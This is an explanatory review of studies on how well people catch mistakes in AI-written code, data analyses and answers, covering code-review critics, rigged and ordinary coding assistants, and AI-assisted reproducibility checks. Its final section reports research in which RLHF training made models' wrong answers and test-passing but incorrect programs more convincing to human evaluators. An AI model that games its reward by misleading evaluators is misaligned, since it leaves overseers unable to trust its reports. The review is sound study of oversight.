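In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied people whose only task was to find problems in AI-written code. These people were contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for its training. Some contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed the bug at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

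Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code in which someone else had planted flaws. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up.

The contractors caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, and fewer than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues had trained to criticise code. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, then because they sometimes didn't know the software library, and lastly because some of the bugs were very hard to find.

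The models detected more bugs than the contractors partly because they flagged problems more readily. The contractors reported the fewest nonexistent problems, CriticGPT reported more, and ChatGPT reported the most, so the models' higher detection rates don't prove that they were better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out bad comments. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment also added little to an AI's review. Unlike those developers, the contractors did better with the review than without it, probably because CriticGPT was better at finding bugs than they were.

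The researchers also tested natural bugs that a contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each review, preferred CriticGPT's review to an unaided person's in 63% of comparisons, and an assisted person's review to an unaided person's in 60%. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the second result as assisted people outperforming unassisted people 60% of the time. That figure measures overall preference, which includes style and conciseness, rather than the share of bugs found. Two equally good sets of reviews would score 50%.

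Neither set of bugs allows a completely fair comparison between people and models. For the inserted bugs, the contractors picked ones that an AI reviewer sometimes missed, which should have made them harder for the models, but CriticGPT had trained on similar bugs. The natural bugs favoured people because a person had already found all of them.

Another test used ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in one of these answers, contractors who saw the claim agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Some contractors may also have believed a false claim. OpenAI acknowledges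 that people sometimes make mistakes after seeing problems a model has invented.

AI critiques helped much less with difficult code. The researchers gave contractors two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one right and one wrong, and 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. People did worse as the problems got harder, and the critiques made no significant difference. The critic was an early version, but the result is worrying because people most need help with hard problems.

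### Newer AI reviewers and coding agents

CriticGPT is a poor guide to current AI reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it was built for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. Their newer reviewer at OpenAI can read a whole project and run the code, and they found that this access helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

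The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. These figures come from OpenAI itself. They aren't detection rates, since people can act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

The reviewer also found a smaller share of known issues in Codex-written code than in human-written code. This may be because Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model and so could miss the same issues. The reviewer's real detection rate could be even lower than measured, because the test only included issues that people had already noticed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean automated review as a guarantee.

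Coding agents edit files and run commands across a whole project, so they produce far more code at once than the assistants in the experiments above. Ryu and colleagues expect developers to miss more vulnerabilities with tools built into the code editor, which produce larger blocks of code that developers can accept with a single keystroke, but they didn't test this. In Oh's experiment, both tools were built into the editor and the results were very different, so the size of the suggestion may matter more than where it appears.

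*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) shows how researchers could make more realistic test material. Agents did the same task in projects where the existing code was either secure or insecure, and they tended to copy the vulnerabilities around them. They often recognised the flaws when asked to review their own work, so agents also seem to do better at reviewing than at noticing problems while they write. The study had no human reviewers, but researchers could use its method to collect errors that an agent really made, in places where they know to look, and then test whether people find them.

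### How the set-ups affect the rates

The developers with the rigged tools weren't reviewing code, and dedicated reviewers would probably catch more than they did, since an instruction to focus on security made such a difference with human-written code. But Oh's survey participants knew they were looking for a vulnerability, and about half found neither one. OpenAI's contractors had nearly an hour for each piece of code and still missed many bugs.

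Motivation was probably low as well. Oh and colleagues paid $12 each to their professionals, who would never have to maintain the program or explain a breach to its users. People may take more care at work. But they also face deadlines there, and the lack of time that the specialists gave as their explanation would be familiar at most software companies.

The planted flaws (ECB, MD5 and SQL injection) are standard examples of what not to do, so anyone who has learned about them can recognise them in seconds. Subtler flaws, or flaws spread over several files, would presumably get past more people. The experiments also left out protections that a company might have, such as a second reviewer and automated security scans. So they could underestimate how often subtle flaws get through, and overestimate it for simple flaws that a scanner catches.

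Except for the contractor study, these experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. The researchers did not show anyone the same flawed code with a human author's name on it, so the developers who copied the generation tool's database query might have copied it just as readily from a colleague.

Finally, unlike a real assistant, a rigged one makes the unsafe suggestion every time. In Oh's experiment, seven of ten developers with the generation tool ended up with a command injection vulnerability, compared with two of ten with no tool. If developers kept the safe suggestions they got, an assistant that made the unsafe suggestion 10% of the time would leave about 7% of programs vulnerable, compared with 20% for developers working without it. The two rates would be equal if the assistant made the unsafe suggestion about 29% of the time.

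The break-even point is about 14% for the weak encryption mode. For SQL injection it is 100%, because developers without a tool did as badly as those with the rigged one. These percentages are very rough because each group had only about ten people, but they show why a high rate of accepting planted flaws isn't enough to determine whether an assistant makes code less secure. That also depends on how often the assistant suggests flawed code when it hasn't been rigged.

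## Security flaws that arise when people write code with AI assistants

Researchers can also test AI assistants without rigging them to produce flaws. They give the same tasks to programmers with and without an ordinary assistant, then have experts look for vulnerabilities in the finished code. Nobody plants the flaws, so their frequency reflects how often the programmers and the assistant introduce them.

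The share of finished programs with flaws depends on both how often the assistant suggests vulnerable code and how often the programmer fixes it. If an assistant suggests vulnerable code in 40% of tasks and programmers fix half of it, 20% of the finished programs are vulnerable. The share is also 20% if the assistant suggests vulnerable code in 20% of tasks and programmers fix none of it. Programmers also add flaws of their own. These experiments can therefore show whether people write more or less secure code with an assistant, but researchers would also have to count the flaws in the suggestions to measure how often people catch them.

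### The first two experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to have access to Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, in a side window from which they could copy code. The other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours.

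Two researchers graded each answer. The table adds up their results; the remaining answers were partly secure, didn't run or were impossible to judge.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
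| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

People with the assistant gave secure answers less often in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest for encryption, where 17 of the 33 participants with the assistant gave an insecure answer, compared with 2 of the 14 without it (p = 0.017).

Two of the other results are less certain than they look. For the database task, the paper's text gives 7% as the share of the unassisted group who wrote code open to SQL injection, but its table gives 21%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, as the paper reports (p = 0.041), only if the 7% figure is used. With 21%, p is about 0.3. In the signing task, only four people gave a secure answer, one with the assistant and three without. The paper reports p = 0.039, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small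 counts better, gives about 0.07.

Perry and colleagues also pooled the five tasks, adjusting for years of programming, student status and whether people had taken a security class. The odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.28 to 1.02, calculated from their coefficient). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the pooled result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The results lean towards less secure code with the assistant, but the abstract's "significantly" is a little too strong.

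Screen recordings show how participants missed the flaws. One participant received a signing function that worked but was insecure. They added a missing import, wrote tests that checked only whether the function worked, and submitted it once the tests passed. Another asked for a function that would refuse to open files outside the folder "/safedir". The assistant's function checked only whether the path started with "/safedir", but a path can start that way and still lead outside the folder.

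*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. Students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can create serious vulnerabilities. Some, chosen at random, got suggestions in their editor from a less powerful Codex model. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 completed code for analysis.

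The students who used the AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. The paper concludes that the assistant introduced no new security risks, though this result does not rule out a small increase.

Within the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Which code had more bugs per line depends on how much of it the students wrote. If they wrote 80%, for example, their own code would have had fewer bugs per line than the suggestions.

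### Why the two results differ

The difference in results seems to come more from the tasks than from professional experience, since both experiments tested mostly students. In most of Perry's tasks, security depends on a choice, such as which cipher to use or how to build a database query, and the program still works if the choice is insecure. Memory bugs in C are more likely to crash the program, and Sandoval's students had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests to help them notice such bugs.

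Perry's participants also did one task in C. The assistant made no clear difference to overall security on that task, although the assisted group made more integer overflow mistakes (where a number gets too large for the space reserved for it). The two experiments therefore roughly agree on similar tasks.

In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), Sandoval looks back at the study and adds that people write so many bugs in C, with or without an assistant, that a difference between the groups can be hard to detect. He thinks the result could be reversed for web applications, and warns that code that is "no worse than control" isn't necessarily safe.

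The assistants also worked differently. Perry's participants could ask for a whole solution and paste it in, while Sandoval's accepted or rejected suggestions as they typed. When Oh and colleagues gave developers rigged tools, the developers accepted far more planted flaws from the tool that wrote code on request than from the one that completed their lines.

Differences in scoring may also have contributed. Perry and colleagues gave each short answer a single security grade, so one bad choice could get the whole answer graded insecure. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs in a longer program, where one extra bug changes the total much less.

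### Free and paid versions of Gemini

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments. It studied 159 developers recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version, and a third had no AI. All of them wrote part of a small Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security but didn't mention that the study was comparing AI tools.

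Two researchers checked each program for five common vulnerabilities and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided. They scored only the 138 programs that worked.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Mean security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
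| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The three groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.077). After adjusting for experience and a few other factors, the odds of avoiding a vulnerability were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as with no AI (95% interval 1.06 to 2.25). That interval excludes 1, but it is not corrected for the three comparisons between pairs of groups. With that correction, p = 0.065. With free Gemini, the odds were 1.31 times as high as with no AI (0.88 to 1.93).

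Based on the published means and standard deviations, the paid group scored 0.45 points higher on the five-point scale than the group without AI (95% interval −0.01 to 0.91), and the free group scored 0.26 points higher (−0.16 to 0.68). This null result practically rules out that Gemini made the code much less secure. It doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, since 0.9 points would be half the average score of the developers without AI.

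The researchers chose a sample of 159 to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Here that means a gap of roughly 0.6 points between the best and worst groups, with the third group halfway between. They would often miss a gap of 0.45 points, especially with 21 programs left out.

Jost and colleagues did not test the vulnerabilities separately, but the difference in password storage looks real. Of the 47 developers without AI, 19 stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 of the 91 who used either version of Gemini. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 38, p ≈ 0.006) and would still be significant after correcting for testing five vulnerabilities. This difference accounts for more than half of the gap in average score between the AI groups and the developers without AI, who scored lower.

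By contrast, almost everyone left the application open to cross-site request forgery. Only four developers said they had taken any measures against it, and none described it as a challenge. Many more knew about SQL injection, and several had asked Gemini about hashing passwords (converting them into a form that is hard to reverse). One developer reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text. Gemini may have helped mainly with the risks that developers already knew to ask about, but this is a guess because the researchers didn't analyse the prompts.

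The groups in the final comparison weren't entirely random. Of the 189 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded 30 for using the wrong tools. They then excluded programs that didn't work, 12 of 53 in the free group and 3 of 53 in the paid group. If this removed the weakest programmers from the free group, that group's average score is too high.

Even so, these results would be hard to reconcile with Perry's estimate that the odds were halved. The model, tasks and participants had all changed, so it is unclear which of them accounts for the difference. Jost and colleagues also cite an experiment by Asare and colleagues with 25 programmers, in which using an assistant was associated with more secure code on the harder of two C tasks and made no difference on the easier one.

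### Asking for secure password storage

The previous section's password experiment with 80 freelancers shows how much the security of code depends on what developers are asked to do. Yardim and colleagues told 20 to use an AI assistant, 20 to store the passwords securely, and 20 to do both, and gave the other 20 neither instruction. They scored the results from 0 to 7, where 6 meets the industry standard.

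On first submission, developers told to store passwords securely averaged 4.0 points, and those also told to use AI averaged 3.3. Developers given neither instruction averaged 1.3, and those told only to use AI averaged 0.3. Of the 40 developers not told about security, 32 left the passwords unprotected, compared with 9 of the 40 who were told.

Participants could use AI whatever their instructions, and 46 reported doing so. The individual results show that, among those who also got the program working, 3 of the 20 without the security instruction hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 22 of the 24 who received it. Some of those 22 used weak methods. Developers using AI could evidently get code that protected the passwords, but they seldom did unless someone asked them to.

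The researchers then asked the 41 developers who had left passwords unprotected to fix this, and 35 submitted a new version. The average score of the group with no initial instruction rose from 1.3 to 5.2. As in the code review experiments, a short reminder made a large difference. Most of these developers could already do the task securely, with or without AI.

Yardim and colleagues also report that, among the 20 people given both instructions, those who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because the seven who ignored the instruction to use AI may have just been less careful about following instructions. Six of them also ignored the security instruction at first.

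The paper also describes a smaller laboratory experiment from 2023 with 21 computer science students, who received the same four kinds of instruction and had up to eight hours. Of the five students told both to use AI and to store passwords securely, four hashed the passwords, compared with two of the five told only to use AI, one of the six told only to store passwords securely, and none of the five given neither instruction.

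These numbers are weak evidence of what the security instruction did by itself. Only 8 of the 21 students got the program to store anything, and none of those 8 were in the group without instructions, so that group had no stored passwords to protect.

The screen recordings are more useful than the finished code because they show which AI suggestions students saw and which they used. One student, told only to use AI, got a ChatGPT answer recommending BCrypt, a hashing method designed to be slow to attack. He adopted the other suggestions but left out BCrypt, and later said he had been unaware of security.

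Another student had been told to store the passwords securely and received a good BCrypt solution, but couldn't import the library and asked ChatGPT for a way to hash passwords without one. The replacement was a fast hash with no salt (random data added to each password so that identical passwords don't look identical in the database). It scored 2 out of 7. An expert who saw only the finished code might have blamed ChatGPT for a weakness that began when the student asked for a workaround.

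### Professionals using a coding agent

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sessions took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes, including the interview.

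The developers chose between writing a function that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, and fixing a bug that mixed up different users' uploaded files. None of the task descriptions mentioned security. The paper says in one place that none of the developers' first prompts mentioned it either, and in another that 12 of the 14 developers left it out. Many had just discussed security risks in the interview, which should have made them more alert.

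Only two developers caught a security issue that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the profile function took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile. The other fixed the upload bug and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. It raised the risk of denial-of-service attacks, which he said he hadn't thought of. Asking was a good habit, but the agent found the problem, so only one developer spotted such a flaw by reading the code.

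Two of 14 is 14%, and with so few people the true share could be much lower or higher. A standard way of calculating the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 2/14, n is 14 and z is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 40%. For the first prompts, where the count is 0 of 14, the interval is from 0% to about 22%.

The 14% is a share of developers, so it doesn't measure what share of the flaws they found. The agent wrote different code for each person, so some may have had more serious flaws to find than others. The interval covers only chance variation. It doesn't account for the researchers recruiting participants partly through personal contacts, or for the possibility that developers may have had lower standards in the study than at work. One developer said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at work.

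Several participants did take their own precautions. One had taken away his agent's permission to write files after it made changes he didn't want. Another began the task by writing a configuration file with rules for the agent. These measures limit what an agent can do or make its code easier to review, but a developer still has to recognise a missing security check.

### Confidence and actual security

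Perry and colleagues reported that, for every task, participants with an AI assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than participants without one rated theirs, although the assisted answers were mostly less secure. This suggests that participants trusted the assistant too much.

The detailed comparisons rest on very few people, however. Among participants whose encryption was insecure, assisted participants rated its security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for unassisted participants, but only two unassisted participants had insecure encryption. In the signing task, the only assisted participant with a secure answer rated their trust in the AI at 1.0, compared with an average of 3.53 among those with insecure answers.

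Jost and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their larger experiment. On a seven-point scale, developers without AI rated the security of their code at 5.23 on average, those with free Gemini at 5.41, and those with paid Gemini at 5.48. The Gemini groups were slightly more confident, and their code was, if anything, slightly more secure. The average program in all three groups had more than half of the five vulnerabilities, so the developers seem to have been overconfident with or without AI.

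People also overestimate how likely they are to write secure code without being told to. Yardim and colleagues told 40 freelancers to store passwords securely, and 31 of them said they would have done so anyway. Of another 40 who weren't given that instruction, 6 stored passwords securely.

Stated distrust didn't lead people to check the code either. Fourteen of the 21 students in the laboratory said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security, but only two students checked every piece of AI-written code before using it. The developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed mostly rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and most of them accepted code without looking for security problems.

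### Whether experience helps

The three studies that examined experience appear to disagree about it.

| Study | People analysed | Kind of experience | Association with secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 | Having taken a security class | Better, barely significant (p = 0.049) |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 | Years of programming | Better, not quite significant (p = 0.059) |
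| Jost and colleagues | 138 | Years of programming | Better, significant |
| Jost and colleagues | 138 | Any security experience | None significant |
| Bappy and colleagues | 14 | Started work before, during or after the spread of AI tools | No pattern |

Jost and colleagues report two different figures for the association between programming experience and avoiding vulnerabilities. In their results table, an extra standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 1.23 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.45), but the text gives 1.43 (1.14 to 1.81). Both figures indicate a modest association. The correlation between years of experience and security score was 0.20, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores.

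The paper concludes that Gemini can't fully replace programming experience. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from one effect being significant and the other not. The estimate for paid Gemini (1.54) is larger than either estimate for five extra years of experience, though it is less certain. The paper also doesn't report whether Gemini helped beginners more than experienced developers, which is needed to judge whether Gemini can replace experience.

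The null result from Bappy and colleagues doesn't contradict this. Their participants had one to five years of experience, so even the most experienced were fairly junior. Only two of the 14 succeeded, too few for any difference between groups to be convincing. Even if both had come from the group of four recent starters, that would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

If the true correlation is about 0.20, researchers need around 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 14 people, the chance is about 10%. The code review experiment by Braz and colleagues found no significant effect of years of experience, but even with 146 participants, it had about a one-in-three chance of missing a correlation this small.

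The two results for security experience may differ because they measure different things. Perry and colleagues chose mistakes that introductory security courses commonly cover, so a class prepared people directly for the tasks. People with security experience also copied less of the assistant's code than others did in two of the five tasks. They copied 9% of its outputs compared with 22% in the encryption task, and 7% compared with 25% in the database task. Jost and colleagues grouped together anyone who had taken a course, worked on security in their spare time or held a security job, and some of those people may never have learned about cross-site request forgery.

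These results don't show that experienced developers are better at catching an AI's mistakes. Jost's result covers all three groups, including the one without AI, so it may only mean that experienced developers write better code themselves. In a survey after the task, 11 developers who used Gemini said they relied on their knowledge or experience to check its output, but they worked remotely, so the researchers couldn't watch them do it.

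Bappy and colleagues saw only one developer find a flaw by reading the code, and she had about two years of experience. She knew that a function for updating profiles has to check who is making the request. More senior developers doing the same task accepted code with vulnerabilities.

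## Experiments on people checking analyses and answers written by models

When a model writes an analysis, a summary or an answer, people can check it in two ways. They can check the *procedure*, by following the model's steps and judging whether they make sense, or the *result*, by comparing the answer with the data or the source text. The programmers in the previous sections mostly checked the result, by running the program, and only sometimes read the code.

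People can check the steps of an analysis or whether its answer is plausible, but either check can miss an error. Suppose an online seller asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November were returned, and the assistant answers 5. It selected the November orders, kept the returned ones and added up the quantities. Each step is sensible, and 5 is a believable number. But the seller wanted to know how many different products were returned, so the right answer is 2.

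### How analysts check an AI's data analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 people with experience in data analysis, all from one large software company, check the work of Code Interpreter. This OpenAI tool writes and runs code to answer questions about data.

This is one of the few studies in which the errors were natural flaws and the researchers knew what they were. They put 660 questions written by data scientists to GPT-4, then gave Code Interpreter 50 of the harder ones that GPT-4 had got wrong. They chose the questions for the experiment from the 22 that Code Interpreter also got wrong.

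Participants could see the tool's explanation, its code and all the data tables, including the intermediate ones. The practice task deliberately included an error, so they knew the answer might be wrong. They had about 40 minutes for up to four tasks and worked at their own pace.

Gu and colleagues wanted to know how people check analyses rather than how often they succeed, but they list the steps of all 52 checks, including whether the analyst noticed a possible problem. The table adds these up for the 39 checks of flawed analyses.

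| What the AI did wrong | Kind of error | Checks in which the analyst noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Left the "Nivea Men" brand out of a list of Nivea products | Misread the data | 4 of 4 |
| Overlooked correct television frequencies in other columns | Misread the data | 4 of 4 |
| Took a column that only flagged the year 2021 for hotel rankings | Misread the data | 5 of 6 |
| Filtered flights in the wrong order and counted bookings as flights | Calculation and data | 4 of 5 |
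| Mishandled bad budget figures for films | Calculation | 4 of 5 |
| Calculated percentages the wrong way round | Calculation | 2 of 5 |
| Compared the cheapest fares instead of average fares | Misread the question | 3 of 6 |
| Counted returned units instead of products | Misread the question | 2 of 4 |

In total, the analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of 39 checks of flawed analyses (72%) and 6 of 13 checks of sound ones (46%). This difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.11, Fisher's exact test), especially since most analysts did several checks, which the test treats as independent. The detection rate could also be lower than 72%, because the analysts might have noticed the wrong problem or later decided that it didn't matter.

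Analysts noticed something in 13 of 14 checks when the AI had misread the data, but in only 5 of 10 when it had misread the question. This is plausible because someone who looks at the product table can see "Nivea Men" there, but no table looks wrong when the AI has correctly answered a slightly different question. But there were only eight flawed tasks, so the difference may come from the particular tasks.

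The analysts usually started with the procedure (41 of 52 checks) and often turned to the data once something bothered them. They noticed 38 possible problems, 30 while mainly following the procedure and 8 while mainly examining the data. In 24 of the 30 cases, they were also using the data tables to help them follow the steps. These counts don't show that following the procedure works better, because the analysts usually began there.

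Reading the AI's explanation and checking the data tables exposed different errors. Two analysts saw from the explanation alone that the steps in the flight analysis were in the wrong order. The explanation also revealed the hotel error, because the AI had written down its assumption about what the column contained. The data tables exposed the missing Nivea products and the problem with the television frequencies. One analyst used general knowledge to object that *Jurassic World* isn't a Bollywood film.

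Analysts who looked at the data didn't always check the AI's answer independently. In the November task, one analyst went through the original orders by hand but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect, then accepted the AI's answer because it matched. Another analyst doubted the flight results at first, then compared the explanation and code with the data and decided that they looked more or less correct.

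Programming skill made little visible difference. The nine people who were very comfortable with programming noticed something in 14 of their 18 checks of flawed analyses, and the other 13 did so in 14 of 21. Some who didn't know Python could follow the steps because they knew SQL, a database query language. One person who had never programmed noticed a problem with the hotel rankings by looking at the data.

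The tasks involved only operations such as filtering, counting and averaging. Statistical models would probably be harder to check, since few people can tell from a table whether a regression coefficient is plausible.

### Teams that used AI to check published research

Researchers can also ask a model to do some of the checking. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 researchers in 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce published results in quantitative social science by rerunning the analyses. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead the work.

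Rerunning code that contains a mistake gives the same wrong number, so the teams also looked for errors. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted or AI-led teams. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams (p = 0.029).

The teams also proposed robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. According to *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, AI-led teams did worse than the other teams by 25 percentage points at proposing comprehensive checks and by 33 points at carrying them out.

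The published version, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. AI assistance had no measurable advantages. It didn't worsen most outcomes, but teams that used it found fewer major errors than teams without it. AI working autonomously reproduced results successfully 37% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues think this could be useful where nobody has the time or money to check papers by hand.

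It seems reasonable to rely on a model's report that it reproduced a paper's results, since a person can compare the new numbers with the published ones. It's much riskier to rely on a model's report that it found no errors, because the AI-led teams found the fewest major errors. A report of no errors from such a team would be weaker evidence that a paper has no major errors than the same report from a human-only team.

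It's less clear why the AI-assisted teams found fewer errors than people without AI. They may have looked mainly where the AI pointed them, like the developers who started from GPT-4's code review. They may also have worked together less well. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which private sessions with AI models made it harder for teams writing papers to reach a shared understanding. The error counts don't directly support either explanation.

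The first version of this experiment appeared in 2025, so its models are well behind current ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a newer randomized study, in which five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers with and without an agent running on GPT-5.4. All five were authors of the study. Only two of the papers were known in advance not to reproduce perfectly, and the person evaluating each paper didn't know which two. This design is better suited to measuring how much an agent helps than how often people miss errors.

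### AI criticism of summaries

AI assistance did help people find flaws in an earlier experiment at OpenAI. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked labelers (people who judge text for AI training) to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries, with no time limit. The summaries were of short stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. Some labelers also saw eight criticisms that a model had written.

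The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others. The human writers produced two versions, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. They described the flaw and later judged whether the labelers had found it.

Labelers found the planted flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms, a difference of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 32, calculated from the published standard errors). Even with help and unlimited time, labelers missed more than half of the flaws.

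The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were right. They accepted 73% of those from unaided labelers and 71% of those from assisted labelers, so the extra criticisms weren't much worse. With assistance, the number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

Labelers reported flaws in 54% of the model's own summaries when they worked without help and in 78% when they had it. Nobody knew how many of these summaries were flawed, so these percentages aren't detection rates. Assisted labelers also rated the summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for unassisted labelers.

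The tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Brodeur's. Saunders and colleagues had trained their model to criticise this kind of summary, and labelers could compare each criticism with a fairly short text. Someone checking an AI's claim about an economics paper may have to read the paper's code and rerun the analysis.

### Training a model on human approval

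AI companies often train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a second model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people can't tell a correct answer from one that is only convincing, training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

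*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork saw a long text, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. None of the participants knew whether the answers came from before or after the training.

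The researchers tried two kinds of training for the reading task. One used people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| Task and training | Evaluators' accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
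| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive", but when the task is to find flaws, it is a miss. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people did not accept fell from 59% before training to 35% after. They calculated these shares only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in misses isn't due to a different set of questions.

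The model's accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases, but people approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often after training. The evaluators in the first row, who had two answers to choose from, ended up doing worse than random guessing.

Three minutes was very little time for the reading task, since the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and would take around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators could search for relevant passages, but they had to rely heavily on the model's argument and any quotations in it. The people who set the correct answers had no time limit. Because every evaluator had the same limit before and after training, the comparison shows the effect of training, but not how much a longer limit would have helped.

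The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. In a pilot, participants had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. A model trained this way should learn to pass simple tests. Still, the evaluators wrote their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program that the model without this training wrote for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

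The programming result is also less certain because it comes from ten people, nine of whom got worse (p = 0.049). Both models were small (7 billion parameters) and are now old, so the size of the effect may be very different for current models.

When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the reward caused much of the problem. But this training is hard to apply to many of the analyses and reports people want from AI, because companies can't score their correctness automatically.

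### Why a fluent answer with a plausible procedure is hard to check

These experiments suggest that people start by reading the model's account of how it reached its answer, because that is the quickest way to check it. They look for signs of trouble, such as a contradiction or a strange number, to decide what to check more closely. A fluent answer may contain an error without any of these signs, so people can miss it.

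The AI's account of its steps also affects what the reader expects. Someone who has just read that the AI added up the returned quantities will expect a total of quantities, and the answer will match. To catch the mistake, they would have to work out the answer from the question without following the AI's steps. That can take nearly as long as doing the analysis, and people use an AI to avoid that work.

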